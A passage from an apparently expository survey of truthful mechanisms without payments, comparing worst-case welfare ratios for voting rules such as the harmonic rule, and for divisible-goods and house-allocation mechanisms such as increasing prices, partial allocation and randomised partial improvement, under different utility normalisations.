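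No such mechanism has a ratio above 2/3. If the voters split evenly, one of the candidates, say B, wins with probability at most 1/2. If B's supporters are the ones who care, the totals are again 75 and 25, so expected welfare is at most 50. Bhaskar and colleagues give a rule that attains 2/3. When a share α of the voters prefers A, it elects A with probability

$$\frac{2\alpha-\alpha^2}{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}.$$

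A candidate with 60 per cent support wins 57 per cent of the time, and one with 90 per cent support wins 84 per cent of the time. The rule is truthful because more support always gives a candidate a higher chance of winning. Its ratio for a given split is at least 1/(1 + 2α − 2α²), and no truthful mechanism can improve on this for any α.

### The harmonic rule

For larger m, Boutilier and colleagues propose the harmonic rule. Half the time it elects a candidate uniformly at random. Otherwise it draws a random voter and elects that voter's k-th choice with probability 1/(kH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m grows like the logarithm of m. With 100 candidates, H is about 5.19, so the drawn voter's first choice wins 19 per cent of the time, the second 10 per cent and the tenth 2 per cent.

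Boutilier and colleagues did not consider truthfulness, but Bhaskar and colleagues point out that the rule is truthful. In the random-voter half, the probabilities fall from the top of the ballot to the bottom, so this half is a mixture of the truthful top-q rules from the previous section. It uses the top-q rule with probability 1/((q + 1)H) for each q below m, and elects a random candidate with the remaining probability 1/H.

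The proof of the guarantee compares the highest total, which belongs to candidate X, with X's harmonic score. Each voter who ranks X in kth place adds 1/k to that score.

1. If a voter ranks X in place k, then k − 1 other candidates are worth at least as much to that voter as X. The voter's values add up to 1, so X is worth at most 1/k. X's total is therefore at most its harmonic score.
2. Each voter hands out 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m = H points, so all the harmonic scores add up to nH. The random-voter half elects X with a probability equal to X's score divided by nH.
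3. If X's score is at least n√(H/m), this probability is at least 1/√(mH).
4. If X's score is lower, X's total is also below n√(H/m). A random candidate has an average total of n/m, which is then at least 1/√(mH) of the optimum.

The rule uses each half with probability 1/2, so its ratio is at least

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{mH}}.$$

This is 0.022 for 100 candidates and 0.0016 for 10,000. A random candidate alone guarantees 0.01 and 0.0001.

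The case distinction loses a factor of two, because both halves of the rule add welfare on every profile. If X's total is wn, the random-voter half achieves at least a share w/H of the optimum, and the random-candidate half achieves a share 1/(mw). The product of these shares is 1/(mH), so their sum is at least 2/√(mH). The rule guarantees half of that bound, 1/√(mH).

### Why the proof fails under unit-range

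Under unit-range, a candidate chosen at random still has expected welfare of at least n/m, but step 1 fails. A voter can value forty candidates at nearly 1, so the candidate ranked fortieth can be worth nearly forty times its harmonic score of 1/40.

Suppose there are a million candidates besides X. One voter in forty likes forty candidates, including X, and ranks X last among those forty. Every other voter likes only their favourite and ranks X last of all. Support is spread evenly over the other candidates, so each has a total of about two millionths of n, while X's total is 0.025n. The harmonic rule elects X with a probability of about 1 in 45,000, and its ratio is 0.00010. This is below the unit-sum guarantee for a million candidates, which is 0.00013 even in its weaker form, so the guarantee does not hold here.

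If each voter's scores add up to 1, each supporter of X values each of the forty candidates at 1/40. X's total falls to a fortieth, but the rivals' totals only halve, because half of their support came from voters with a single favourite. The ratio on this profile rises sixteenfold to 0.0016, although the ballots and the lottery are the same.

According to Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, the harmonic rule's unit-range ratio is of order 1/(m^(2/3) (log m)^(1/3)). This is smaller by only a factor of (log m)^(1/3) than m^(−2/3), the best order for truthful ordinal mechanisms under unit-range.

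### A limit for every ordinal rule

Under unit-sum, no ordinal rule, truthful or not, can have a ratio of a higher order than 1/√m. Boutilier and colleagues prove this by dividing the voters into √m equal groups, each with a different favourite candidate, which makes ten groups for 100 candidates.

An ordinal rule uses only the rankings, and at least one of the ten favourites, say F, wins with probability at most 1/10. Suppose the voters who rank F first value F at 1 and every other candidate at 0, while the remaining voters value all candidates at about 0.01. F's total is 0.109n, and no other candidate's total exceeds 0.009n. Expected welfare is at most 0.019n, or 17 per cent of the optimum. For general m, the same calculation gives an upper bound of 2/√m on this fraction.

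The nearly flat values in this profile cannot occur under unit-range, but Ebadian and colleagues find another profile that gives a limit of the same order. Suppose 100 voters each have a different favourite and are split into ten groups of ten, with each group sharing a second choice. At least one of these second choices wins with probability at most 1/10. If the ten voters in its group value it at nearly 1 and all other voters care only about their favourites, its total is about 10 and every other candidate's is about 1. Expected welfare is then at most about 1.9, compared with about 10 for the best candidate.

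Ebadian and colleagues also give a rule that achieves a ratio of order 1/√m on both scales. It draws a committee of √m candidates from a lottery under which, for every candidate X, fewer than n/√m voters on average prefer X to every committee member. Such a lottery always exists. The rule then elects a random committee member with probability 1/2, and otherwise a random candidate from all m.

Let X be the best candidate. Any voter who does not prefer X to the whole committee values some member at least as much as X. The other voters lose at most 1 each, so the committee members' totals add up to at least X's total minus n/√m on average. A random member achieves 1/√m of that sum. A random candidate's average total is at least n/m, which is 1/√m of the missing n/√m. Adding the two gives at least 1/√m of X's total, and since the mechanism uses each with probability 1/2, the ratio is at least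 1/(2√m). This bound holds whenever no value exceeds 1 and each voter's values add up to at least 1, which is true on both scales.

This rule cannot be truthful, since its unit-range ratio exceeds the m^(−2/3) limit for truthful ordinal mechanisms when m is large. The best ratio for ordinal rules is therefore the same on both scales, up to constant factors, and a larger gap appears only when the rule must also be truthful. Requiring truthfulness lowers the best ratio by a factor of order √(log m) under unit-sum and m^(1/6) under unit-range.

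The committee rule has an advantage over truthful ordinal mechanisms because it compares ballots. If many voters have different favourites but share a lower choice, a small committee can satisfy them only by including that candidate. A truthful ordinal mechanism can do little more than draw one ballot, on which the shared choice does not stand out. Bhaskar and colleagues explain the gap by saying that a truthful mechanism may as well treat all voters equally and so cannot favour those with larger total utility. That seems incomplete, because the symmetrisation lemma makes any rule, including the committee rule, treat voters equally without lowering its ratio.

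A rule can more easily make up for missing scores if voters answer honestly. Amanatidis and colleagues let a deterministic rule ask each voter for the values of a few candidates in addition to the ranking. With on the order of (log m)² questions per voter, the ratio stays above a constant for any number of candidates m. This requires no normalisation, because the answers show how much each voter has at stake. Under unit-sum, comparison questions are enough, such as whether one candidate is worth at least twice as much as another.

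### The limit for truthful ordinal mechanisms

Bhaskar and colleagues prove that under unit-sum no truthful ordinal mechanism has a ratio above 8/√(m log m), so the harmonic rule's ratio is of the best possible order. Their proof uses a separate profile for each place r on the ballot, in which some voters put X in place r and value their top r candidates at 1/r each, and the others rank X last and value the candidates almost equally. To do well on this profile, a mechanism must elect the r-th choice on a drawn ballot with probability at least a constant times 1/(r log m). It must do so for every r at once, but the probabilities add up to 1, and the sum of 1/r is of order log m. Holding votes between two random candidates barely helps, as in the unit-range profile with 1,001 candidates.

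Bhaskar and colleagues also extend the harmonic rule to committees of k candidates, where a voter's utility is the sum of the members' values. With probability 1/2 the mechanism picks k random candidates, and otherwise it elects one candidate by the harmonic lottery. Its ratio is at least 1/(4√(m log m)) for every k. All of these results are for unit-sum. For unit-range, they cite the bounds of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen instead of proving their own.

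Bhaskar and Ghosh showed that no truthful mechanism can achieve an approximation ratio better than order 1/√m when each voter's scores add up to 1. Truthful mechanisms that use the scores could therefore improve on the harmonic rule by at most a factor of order √(log m).

### How many candidates it takes

The orders of magnitude alone do not show for which m the best unit-sum ratio is higher. To prove that it is, the harmonic rule's guarantee must exceed the unit-range limit of Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, which is 5/m^(2/3):

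$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{mH}} > \frac{5}{m^{2/3}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad m > 10^6\,H^3.$$

H is about 24 when m is in the tens of billions, so the inequality holds only from about 14 billion candidates on.

The constants behind that number are loose, so it does not estimate the real crossover. Adding the two halves of the harmonic rule gives a guarantee of 1/√(mH), which changes the condition to m > 15,625 H³, and 110 million candidates are then enough. The unit-range limit is also loose. Its constant of 5 comes from rounding that makes the bound valid from m = 20, but for large m the same profile gives nearly 3/m^(2/3), which lowers the threshold to about three million. Better mechanisms for unit-sum or worse profiles for unit-range could lower it much further.

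The bound of 8/√(m log m) is also loose. It is below the limit of 2/√m for all ordinal rules only when m exceeds about nine million.

With few candidates, exact calculations are possible. *Computational Aspects of Distortion* (Ebadian, Latifian and colleagues, 2026) shows that under unit-sum the worst case for an ordinal rule always occurs when each voter divides the 1 equally among some number of top choices, because any other scores are a weighted average of such lists. For example, (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) is 20 per cent of (1, 0, 0), 20 per cent of (1/2, 1/2, 0) and 60 per cent of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With five candidates, the worst profile then contains at most 30 types of ballot, and an optimisation program can find the worst mixture. The table converts the paper's distortions into ratios and adds the guarantee of 1/√(mH).

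| Candidates | Harmonic rule, guaranteed | Harmonic rule, exact | Best ordinal rule using one random ballot | Limit for any ordinal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.577 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 0.426 | 0.439 | 0.535 | 0.545 |
| 4 | 0.346 | 0.364 | 0.457 | 0.478 |
| 5 | 0.296 | 0.315 | 0.404 | 0.434 |

The harmonic rule has the best order for large m but is clearly not the best rule for small m. With two or three candidates, its worst profile is one on which every voter wants only X, because it elects a random candidate half the time. The best one-ballot rule for five candidates elects the drawn voter's first choice 66 per cent of the time and never elects their last choice. Requiring truthfulness worsens the worst-case ratio very little here, since the best one-ballot rules are truthful and, with three candidates, come within 0.01 of the limit for all ordinal rules.

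With three candidates, no truthful ordinal mechanism can achieve a ratio above 0.545 under unit-sum, while one achieves 0.616 under unit-range. With two candidates, the best ratios are 2/3 under unit-sum and 1 under unit-range. The best ratio for truthful ordinal mechanisms is therefore provably higher under unit-range for two and three candidates. It is provably higher under unit-sum from about three million candidates, but the number at which the order changes is unknown.

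### Distances instead of scores

Another branch of the literature avoids choosing a scale by treating voters and candidates as points in a space and a voter's disutility as the distance to the winner. The distance between two candidates is the same for everyone, and each voter's distances to the two must add up to at least that much, which gives all voters a common unit. The ratio now compares costs, so it is at least 1. According to *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (2026), the best deterministic rule has a ratio of exactly 3, however many candidates there are. It cannot be lower because, if a rule elects A in a tied vote, half the voters could be midway between A and B and the others right next to B. If A and B are 1 apart, the average distance is then 0.75 to A and 0.25 to B. Electing a random voter's favourite, which is truthful, achieves 3 − 2/n (*Distortion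 in Online Voting* (2026)). Randomised rules that need not be truthful can do better, and *Draw, Then Draw* (2026) gives one with a ratio of 2.1441, close to the lower limit of 2.1126 that Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues cite. The harmonic rule has no finite ratio here, as *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) notes, because if all the voters are at the same point as one candidate, the optimal cost is zero, yet the rule may elect somebody far away.

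## Dividing goods without payments, and benchmarks that need no common scale

A mechanism has more freedom when dividing goods such as computing time or company shares than in elections or room lotteries, because it can give an agent most of one good and a little of another. *Strategy-proof Allocation of Multiple Items between Two Agents without Payments or Priors* (Guo and Conitzer, 2010) studies the smallest case, in which two agents divide several goods and neither can pay the other. An agent's utility is the sum over the goods of its share times its value for the whole good, so half of a good worth 0.6 adds 0.3. If a good cannot be split, an agent's share is its probability of getting the good.

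Values are unit-sum, so an agent who gets everything has a utility of 1. They are normalised because no truthful mechanism could come close to the optimum without a common scale.

The optimum gives each good to the agent who values it more. Cutting every good in half ignores the reports and always gives a welfare of 1, since each agent gets half of everything. The optimum is at most 2, so the even split has a ratio of 1/2, and a mechanism that uses the reports is worth having only if its ratio is higher.

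### Artificial money and rising prices

Guo and Conitzer's increasing-price mechanisms work as follows.

1. A coin toss makes one agent the buyer and gives it one unit of artificial money, which is worthless afterwards.
2. The buyer spends the money on the goods. The price of each good rises with the amount the buyer has already spent on it.
3. The other agent gets everything the buyer leaves.

The mechanism chooses the buyer's purchases based on the values the buyer reported. Reporting truthfully is best for the buyer because the price schedule is fixed in advance and the other agent's report has no effect.

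In one version, the price per unit of a good is 2x + 0.313 once the buyer has spent x on it. One unit of money then buys one whole good, or 72 per cent of each of two goods. The last bit of a good costs more than seven times as much as the first, so a buyer buys all of one good only if it values that good far more than the other.

Suppose A values the two goods at (1, 0) and B at (0.5, 0.5). The best division gives A the first good and B the second, for a welfare of 1.5. If A is the buyer, A takes the first good and B gets the second, which is optimal. If B is the buyer, B takes 72 per cent of each good, worth 0.72 to B, and A gets 28 per cent of the first good, so welfare is 1. The average is 1.25, which is 83 per cent of the optimum.

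The same mechanism would do worse with a flat price of 1. A buyer with values (0.51, 0.49) would take all of the first good, despite valuing it only slightly more than the second, and leave A with the one A doesn't want. Average welfare would be 1, compared with an optimum of 1.49.

For two goods, Guo and Conitzer prove that the version with slope 2 has a ratio between 0.828 and 0.829. They also show that no truthful mechanism that hands out all the goods can exceed 0.841. To get this limit, they restrict values to multiples of 1/50, so that truthfulness and a given ratio become linear inequalities in the agents' shares. A linear program then finds the highest ratio that satisfies them all. The limit also holds for more than two goods, because a mechanism must still achieve its ratio when both agents care about only two of them.

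Cheung (2016), in *Better Strategyproof Mechanisms without Payments or Prior*, solved the same program with values in steps of 1/400 and lowered the limit to 5/6, with an error below one in a billion. Cheung then used the pattern in the solution to derive a mechanism with a ratio of exactly 5/6. It gives agent 1 a share of 1/2 + f(t₁) − f(t₂) of the first good, where t₁ and t₂ are the two agents' values for that good and f is a fixed increasing function. The function is flat below 1/5 and above 4/5, so the mechanism treats an agent who values one good at 0.8 like one who values only that good.

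Guo and Conitzer state their limit for all truthful mechanisms, but Cheung points out that their program covers only mechanisms that hand out everything. A mechanism that may throw some goods away can do better. Cheung constructs one with a ratio above 0.8336, just over 5/6, and shows that none can exceed 0.8644. Throwing goods away can raise welfare because the threat of losing part of a share makes lying less attractive, which lets the mechanism respond more strongly to honest reports.

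### Many goods

The advantage over the even split shrinks as the number of goods grows. With the same price schedule of slope 2, suppose there are 100 goods and A wants only the first. B values the first at 0.069 and each of the others at 0.0094, so the first good is worth 7.4 times as much to B as any other. The final price of a good is also 7.4 times its starting price, so when B is the buyer, spending everything on the first good is an optimal choice for B. A then gets the other 99 goods, which it does not value, and welfare is 0.07. When A is the buyer, welfare is 1.93. The average is 1, or 52 per cent of the optimum.

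A steeper schedule delays this. With the best slope for each number of goods, Guo and Conitzer's formula gives a guarantee of about 0.70 for three goods, 0.65 for a hundred and 0.59 for a million. But the guarantee approaches 1/2 as the number of goods grows. Cheung cites a proof by Han and colleagues that the ratio falls to 1/2 for every mechanism in which a coin toss picks one agent to choose from a fixed set of divisions.

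### Multiplying utilities instead of adding them

Starting from the allocation that maximises the product of the agents' utilities helps a mechanism stay above 1/2 with any number of goods. Economists call this allocation the Nash solution, after John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining. Network engineers, who use it to share bandwidth, call it proportionally fair, because moving to any other allocation changes the agents' utilities by percentages that add up to zero or less. A market reaches the same allocation if each agent has one unit of artificial money and prices adjust until the agents' purchases exactly use up the goods.

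Rescaling an agent's values does not change this allocation. If we multiply one agent's values by 100, the product rises a hundredfold for every allocation, so the same allocation still maximises it. Suppose A values two goods at (60, 40) and B values them at (8, 2). The sum is highest if A gets everything, but if we multiply B's values by 100, it is highest if B gets everything. The product is highest in both cases if A gets the second good and a sixth of the first, and B gets the rest. Adding a constant to an agent's values could change the result, but here the zero point is fixed because getting nothing is worth zero.

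Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel (2012), in *Mechanism Design for Fair Division*, use this allocation as a benchmark for each agent separately. Write $u_i(x)$ for agent i's utility under the mechanism's allocation x, and $u_i(x^*)$ for its utility in the Nash solution. The ratio of the mechanism is the lowest value, over all profiles and all agents, of

$$\frac{u_i(x)}{u_i(x^*)}.$$

The numerator and the denominator belong to the same agent, so the agent's multiplier cancels. The ratio therefore doesn't require weighing one agent's happiness against another's, whereas unit-range and unit-sum normalisation both set such a weighting.

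The Nash solution is not truthful. In the example where A values the two goods at (1, 0) and B values them at (0.5, 0.5), it gives A the first good and B the second, so B's utility is 0.5. If B reports (0.9, 0.1) instead, B also gets 44 per cent of the first good, and B's true utility rises to 0.72.

### Partial allocation

Cole and colleagues remove the incentive to lie by discarding part of each agent's share. Their partial allocation mechanism has three steps.

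1. Compute the Nash solution x* from the reports.
2. For each agent i, compute the Nash solution $x^*_{-i}$ that the other agents would have if i were absent.
3. Give agent i the fraction $f_i$ of everything it gets in x*, and throw the rest away, where

$$f_i = \frac{\prod_{k \neq i} u_k(x^*)}{\prod_{k\neq i} u_k(x^*_{-i})}.$$

The fraction measures how much agent i's presence costs the others. An agent who takes nothing that anyone else wants keeps its whole share.

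In the example, an honest B takes only the second good, which does not reduce A's utility, so B keeps all of it and has a utility of 0.5. If B lies, A's utility falls from 1 to 0.56, so B keeps 56 per cent of a bundle worth 0.72, for a utility of 0.40. When both are honest, A keeps only half of the first good, because B would have had both goods without A and has only one with A.

The proof of truthfulness takes a few lines. If the mechanism settles on allocation x before the reduction, agent i's final utility is

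$$f_i\,u_i(x) = \frac{u_i(x)\,\prod_{k\neq i} u_k(x)}{\prod_{k\neq i} u_k(x^*_{-i})}.$$

Agent i's report has no effect on the denominator, because the mechanism computes it without i. The numerator is the product of all the utilities, with i's true utility and the others' reported ones. When i reports honestly, the mechanism chooses the allocation that maximises this product, so no other report can make it larger.

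Taking logarithms turns products into sums, and the discarded share then corresponds to the payment in the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each bidder for the loss it causes the others. Cole and colleagues note this connection and regard discarding goods as a substitute for money.

No agent ends up with less than 1/e, or about 0.368, of its utility in the Nash solution. The proof uses the rule about percentage gains. When the others move from x* to the allocation they would have without i, agent i loses 100 per cent, so the others' percentage gains add up to at most 100. The product in the denominator is largest if the n − 1 others share this gain equally, and each then gains a fraction 1/(n − 1). Therefore

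$$f_i \;\ge\; \Big(1+\frac{1}{n-1}\Big)^{-(n-1)} = \Big(1-\frac1n\Big)^{n-1} > \frac1e.$$

The guarantee holds for any number of goods. It also holds for agents who want goods in fixed proportions, such as a computing job that needs two processors for every unit of memory. When values are additive, no agent prefers another's reduced share to its own.

### One good and identical agents

The worst profile for partial allocation is also the simplest, with n agents sharing a single good. The Nash solution gives each agent 1/n. Without agent i, each of the others would get 1/(n − 1), so i keeps exactly the fraction (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) of its share.

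| Agents | Fraction each agent keeps | Good thrown away |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.444 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.387 | 61% |
| 100 | 0.370 | 63% |

With two agents and a single good, the mechanism discards half of the good, so its welfare is 1/2 on the unit-sum scale, where the optimum is 1. Splitting the good equally or giving it to a random agent achieves the optimum. Both rules also give each agent its full Nash utility, though the random rule does so only on average. Agents have nothing to lie about when there is only one good, so discarding half of it prevents no manipulation.

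The order reverses if each of the n agents wants a different good. Partial allocation then gives each agent all of the good it wants, because no agent's share reduces what the others can get. An even split gives each agent 1/n of the good it wants, and giving everything to a random agent is no better on average. Both simple rules have a worst-case ratio of 1/n against the Nash solution, while the ratio for partial allocation stays above 1/e, about 0.368.

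Cole and colleagues also prove that no truthful mechanism can guarantee every agent more than (n + 1)/(2n) of its Nash utility, which is 3/4 for two agents and approaches 1/2 as n grows. One version of their proof uses two agents and 1,002 goods. Each agent has a different favourite good, which it values at 1,001, and it values every other good at 1.

1. In the Nash solution, each agent gets its favourite and half of the 1,000 ordinary goods, worth 1,501.
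2. Suppose agent 1 pretends to value all the goods equally. The Nash solution for these reports gives it everything except agent 2's favourite, which is 1,001 goods.
3. A mechanism that guarantees a share ρ of the Nash utility must now give agent 1 about a fraction ρ of these goods. Since the reports no longer single out agent 1's true favourite, we can assume that agent 1 gets a fraction ρ of that too. Its true utility is then about 1,001ρ + 1,000ρ = 2,001ρ.
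4. Agent 2 can tell the same lie. Truthfulness therefore requires that the honest profile already gives both agents 2,001ρ. They cannot both have more than 1,501, because the Nash solution is Pareto-efficient, so ρ is at most about 0.75.

For many agents the best guarantee therefore lies somewhere between 0.368 and 0.5.

When there are many people and few goods, strong demand matching, another mechanism by Cole and colleagues, comes much closer to the benchmark. Their example is the Czech privatisation of the early 1990s, in which over 90 per cent of eligible citizens bought vouchers to bid for shares in 1,491 firms. The mechanism gives everyone one unit of artificial money and raises the prices of overdemanded goods until it can satisfy each agent with part of a single good. If every good has a market price of at least k, meaning that the agents would spend at least k budgets on it, each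 agent gets at least k/(k + 1) of its Nash utility. With one good and n agents, the price rises to n, everyone gets 1/n and none of the good is wasted.

### A little lying for a larger share

A designer can also accept some manipulation. Bei, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *The Incentive Guarantees Behind Nash Welfare in Divisible Resources Allocation*, measure it as the largest factor by which lying can raise an agent's utility. That factor is 2 for the Nash solution and 1 for a truthful mechanism. They give a family of mechanisms between the two, where for any c from 0 to 1, no agent can gain more than a factor of 2^(1−c) by lying, and every agent gets at least e^(−c) of its Nash utility if all are honest.

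At c = 0 this mechanism is the Nash solution, and at c = 1 it is partial allocation. At c = 1/2, a lie can raise an agent's utility by at most 41 per cent, and every agent gets at least 61 per cent of the benchmark. Bei and colleagues show that no deterministic mechanism with the same limit on gains from lying can guarantee every agent more than 2^(−c) of the benchmark, which is 71 per cent at c = 1/2. *Learning Payment-Free Resource Allocation Mechanisms* (2023) also gives up exact truthfulness, using learned mechanisms that achieve a higher product of utilities than partial allocation.

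### Partial allocation and the sum

The product can also help with Guo and Conitzer's original goal, the sum of unit-sum utilities. Cole, Gkatzelis and Goel report in *Positive Results for Mechanism Design without Money* that, with two agents, the Nash solution always achieves at least 93.3 per cent of the highest sum. Partial allocation discards too much of this when the agents want the same things, and the even split does badly when they want different things, so they compute both and choose the one with the higher welfare.

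Combining two truthful mechanisms in this way usually destroys truthfulness, because an agent may lie to influence which one is chosen. Here the combination stays truthful because the two agents always agree on which mechanism is better, so neither gains by lying to change the choice. If their utilities in the Nash solution are a and b, partial allocation multiplies the first agent's utility by b and the second's by a, so both end up with ab. Under the even split, both get 1/2.

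The ratio follows from a short calculation. Let W be the highest possible sum.

- The even split achieves 1, so its ratio is 1/W, which is at least 2/3 if W is at most 3/2.
- Neither utility can exceed 1, so in the best division the two have a product of at least W − 1. The Nash solution has the highest product, so partial allocation achieves at least 2(W − 1). Its ratio is at least 2 − 2/W, which is more than 2/3 if W is above 3/2.

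This argument does not depend on the number of goods, so the guarantee of 2/3 still holds when that of increasing-price mechanisms has fallen towards 1/2. With two goods, however, increasing-price mechanisms do better than the combined mechanism on the first two of these profiles and equally well on the third.

| Values of A | Values of B | Optimum | Even split | Rising prices, slope 2 | Partial allocation |
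|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.9 | 1.8 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The second row is the worst case for the combined mechanism, because both of its parts achieve only 1. A keeps only half of the good it strongly prefers. Cheung reduces this loss by giving the agents unequal weights in the product. With a weight of 0.5 on B's utility, A would keep 71 per cent of its share instead of half, and B would lose almost nothing. The same weights do worse if A and B swap preferences, so Cheung averages the two opposite weightings with the combined mechanism. This raises the ratio slightly, to 0.67776, which shows that 2/3 is not the limit.

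| Two agents, unit-sum values | Ratio with two goods | Ratio with any number of goods |
|---|---|---|
| Even split | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Linear rising prices | 0.828 | falls towards 0.5 |
| Better of partial allocation and even split | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Cheung's mixture | at least 0.678 | at least 0.678 |
| Limit if the mechanism hands out everything | 0.833 | 0.833 |
| Limit for all truthful mechanisms | 0.864 | 0.864 |

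These ratios hold only for two agents. Cole and colleagues report a result of Han and colleagues that no truthful mechanism has a useful worst-case ratio for the sum when the numbers of agents and goods can both grow without limit.

### Assigning items against the Nash bargaining solution

When each agent must receive exactly one item, a mechanism cannot discard shares. Abebe and colleagues observe that partial allocation of houses would leave some people homeless while houses stood empty. They adapt both the benchmark and the mechanism to this case.

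Their benchmark starts from a fallback, a uniformly random item, which is worth $o_i$ to agent i. The Nash bargaining solution is the lottery over assignments that maximises the product of everyone's gains over the fallback:

$$\max_p\; \prod_i \big(u_i(p) - o_i\big).$$

Adding a constant to an agent's values now changes nothing either, because it shifts $u_i$ and $o_i$ by the same amount. The benchmark assignment is therefore the same for every von Neumann–Morgenstern representation of the agents' preferences.

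Adding a positive constant to an agent's values does, however, push the ratio towards 1, because Abebe and colleagues divide the agent's whole utility under the mechanism by its whole utility in the benchmark, without subtracting the fallback. Their worst-case bounds cover all non-negative values. The ratio is lowest when the agent's worst item is worth 0, so a guarantee for that case also holds when the worst item is worth more.

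By this measure, random priority's worst-case ratio is no better than that of assigning items uniformly at random. Suppose agent 1 values item 1 at 1 and the other items at 0, while every other agent i values item 1 at 1 and item i at just under 1. The benchmark gives each agent i item i almost for certain, so agent 1 has a utility of nearly 1. Under random priority, whoever comes first takes item 1, so agent 1 gets it with probability 1/n. A uniformly random item is always worth at least 1/n of an agent's favourite, so ignoring the reports guarantees a ratio at least as good.

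Other ordinal mechanisms have the same problem. Take n − 1 agents who all rank item 1 first and each have a different second choice. Agent 1 hardly values its second choice, while the others value theirs almost as much as item 1. The last agent is happy with anything except item 1. At least one of the n − 1 agents gets item 1 with probability at most 1/(n − 1). We can let that agent be agent 1, because the rankings are the same whichever of them has no good alternative. The benchmark gives agent 1 item 1 for certain, so every ordinal mechanism, truthful or not, has a ratio of at most 1/(n − 1).

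Abebe and colleagues' truthful mechanism, randomised partial improvement, uses the values to recognise such an agent.

1. Choose half of the agents at random.
2. Run partial allocation for these agents, counting only their gains over a random item.
3. Give each of them half of the resulting probabilities, and fill up the rest with a random item, so that everyone chosen gets exactly one item.
4. Repeat with the remaining agents and what is left of the items. When fewer than four agents remain, assign the rest at random.

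The penalty is now a random item instead of discarded goods. Serving only half of the agents at a time leaves enough items to supply this filling. Each agent needs at most 1 − 1/(2e), or about 0.82, of an item as filling, so n/2 agents need at most about 0.41n, and step 3 leaves at least half of all the items available. The mechanism uses an agent's report only in the round that serves the agent, and the report cannot influence when that round comes or what is left by then. Since partial allocation is truthful, the mechanism is therefore truthful too.

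An agent is in the first round with probability at least 1/2, receives half of its partial allocation, and partial allocation loses at most a factor of e. This would guarantee 1/(4e), or 9 per cent, of the benchmark if an agent's Nash utility could never fall when competitors leave, but it can. Suppose three agents value items X, Y and Z at (1, 2, 0), (0, 2, 1) and (0, 0, 1). With all three present, the highest product gives each agent one item, in that order, and the second agent has a utility of 2. If the third agent leaves, the highest product gives the first agent half of X and half of Y, and the second agent half of Y and half of Z. The second agent's utility falls to 1.5.

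If ρ is the largest factor by which this can happen, the guarantee is 1/(4eρ). Abebe and colleagues prove that in the worst case ρ is at most of order 2^(2√log n), which grows more slowly than any power of n, and at least of order 2^(√log n / 2). When n is large, the guarantee therefore far exceeds 1/(n − 1), the limit for ordinal mechanisms. If the logarithms are base 2 and the unstated constant is 1, the guarantee for 10,000 agents is about 1/1,700, above the ordinal limit of 1/9,999, but for 100 agents it is about 1/390, below the ordinal limit of 1/99. The bad cases for ρ are very contrived, though, and ρ never exceeded 1 in a large set of instances that Abebe and colleagues tried. With ρ = 1, the guarantee exceeds the ordinal limit for 12 or more agents.

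### Why random priority can be both best and worst

Random priority's approximation ratio for the sum of utilities is of order 1/√n, and no truthful mechanism achieves a higher order, whether or not it uses numerical utilities. Abebe and colleagues' mechanism therefore cannot beat random priority by more than a constant factor on that measure, although it does far better when the benchmark is the Nash bargaining solution.

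One reason is that one agent's bad luck barely changes the sum. In the profile where agent 1 wants only item 1, with 100 agents, random priority gives agent 1 a hundredth of its benchmark utility, so the per-agent ratio is 0.01. But nearly everyone else gets an item worth about 1 to them, so total welfare is at least 98 out of 100, and the ratio of sums is at least 0.98.

The Nash bargaining solution can also have low total welfare. In the earlier profile with 100 specialists and a crowd of 9,900, truthful mechanisms are limited to about 4 per cent of the optimum. A random item is worth 0.0002 to each member of the crowd, or 1.98 to the crowd as a whole, and the Nash bargaining solution never gives anyone less than this fallback. The star, which the whole crowd wants most, supplies at most 1. The remaining 0.98 must come from at least 98 of the 100 specialist items, which the crowd values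 at only 0.01 each. Total welfare is then at most 4, while the optimum is 101. A mechanism could therefore match the Nash bargaining solution for every agent and still achieve only 4 per cent of the optimum.

How one combines the agents' results matters as much as the benchmark. Garg and colleagues compare the geometric mean of utilities under probabilistic serial with the highest possible one, and prove a ratio of at least 1/(ln n + 1), which is 0.098 for 10,000 agents. The geometric mean is the n-th root of the product, so, as with the Nash solution, the agents' scales don't affect the comparison. For the sum of utilities, the same mechanism's ratio is of order 1/√n, or 0.01, and measured agent by agent against the Nash bargaining solution it is at most 0.0001. If one agent in a hundred gets only 1/99 of its benchmark utility and the others get all of theirs, the geometric mean falls by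 less than 5 per cent, but the per-agent ratio falls to 1/99.

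## A scale derived from axioms, and loss instead of ratio

Unit-range and unit-sum each fix one set of utilities per agent, but the agents' preferences don't determine which scale to use, and in elections the best possible ratio depends on that choice. Anyone who relies on such a ratio therefore needs a reason for adding up utilities on the chosen scale. With benchmarks based on the product of utilities, we don't have to choose a multiplier for each agent, but we still have to know what each agent's fallback is worth.

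### Reasons for normalising, and two objections

Aziz collects the reasons researchers give for normalising utilities. Preferences don't determine each agent's multiplier, and normalising fixes it, so the total no longer depends on the units in which agents state their utilities. Normalising also gives agents an equal say. Without a common scale, maximising the total favours the agents with the largest numbers, while trying to help the worst-off agent favours those with the smallest. Another reason is to limit exaggeration, since under a rule that maximises the reported total, an agent who reports the highest value for every item gets all the items. The last reason, which Aziz calls "self-serving", is that researchers have little hope of proving useful guarantees without a scale, which explains why the assumption is popular but doesn't make it more plausible.

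The argument about exaggeration is weak for truthful mechanisms, because agents have no reason to exaggerate. An ordinal mechanism never receives numerical utilities, so the scale matters only to whoever evaluates the result.

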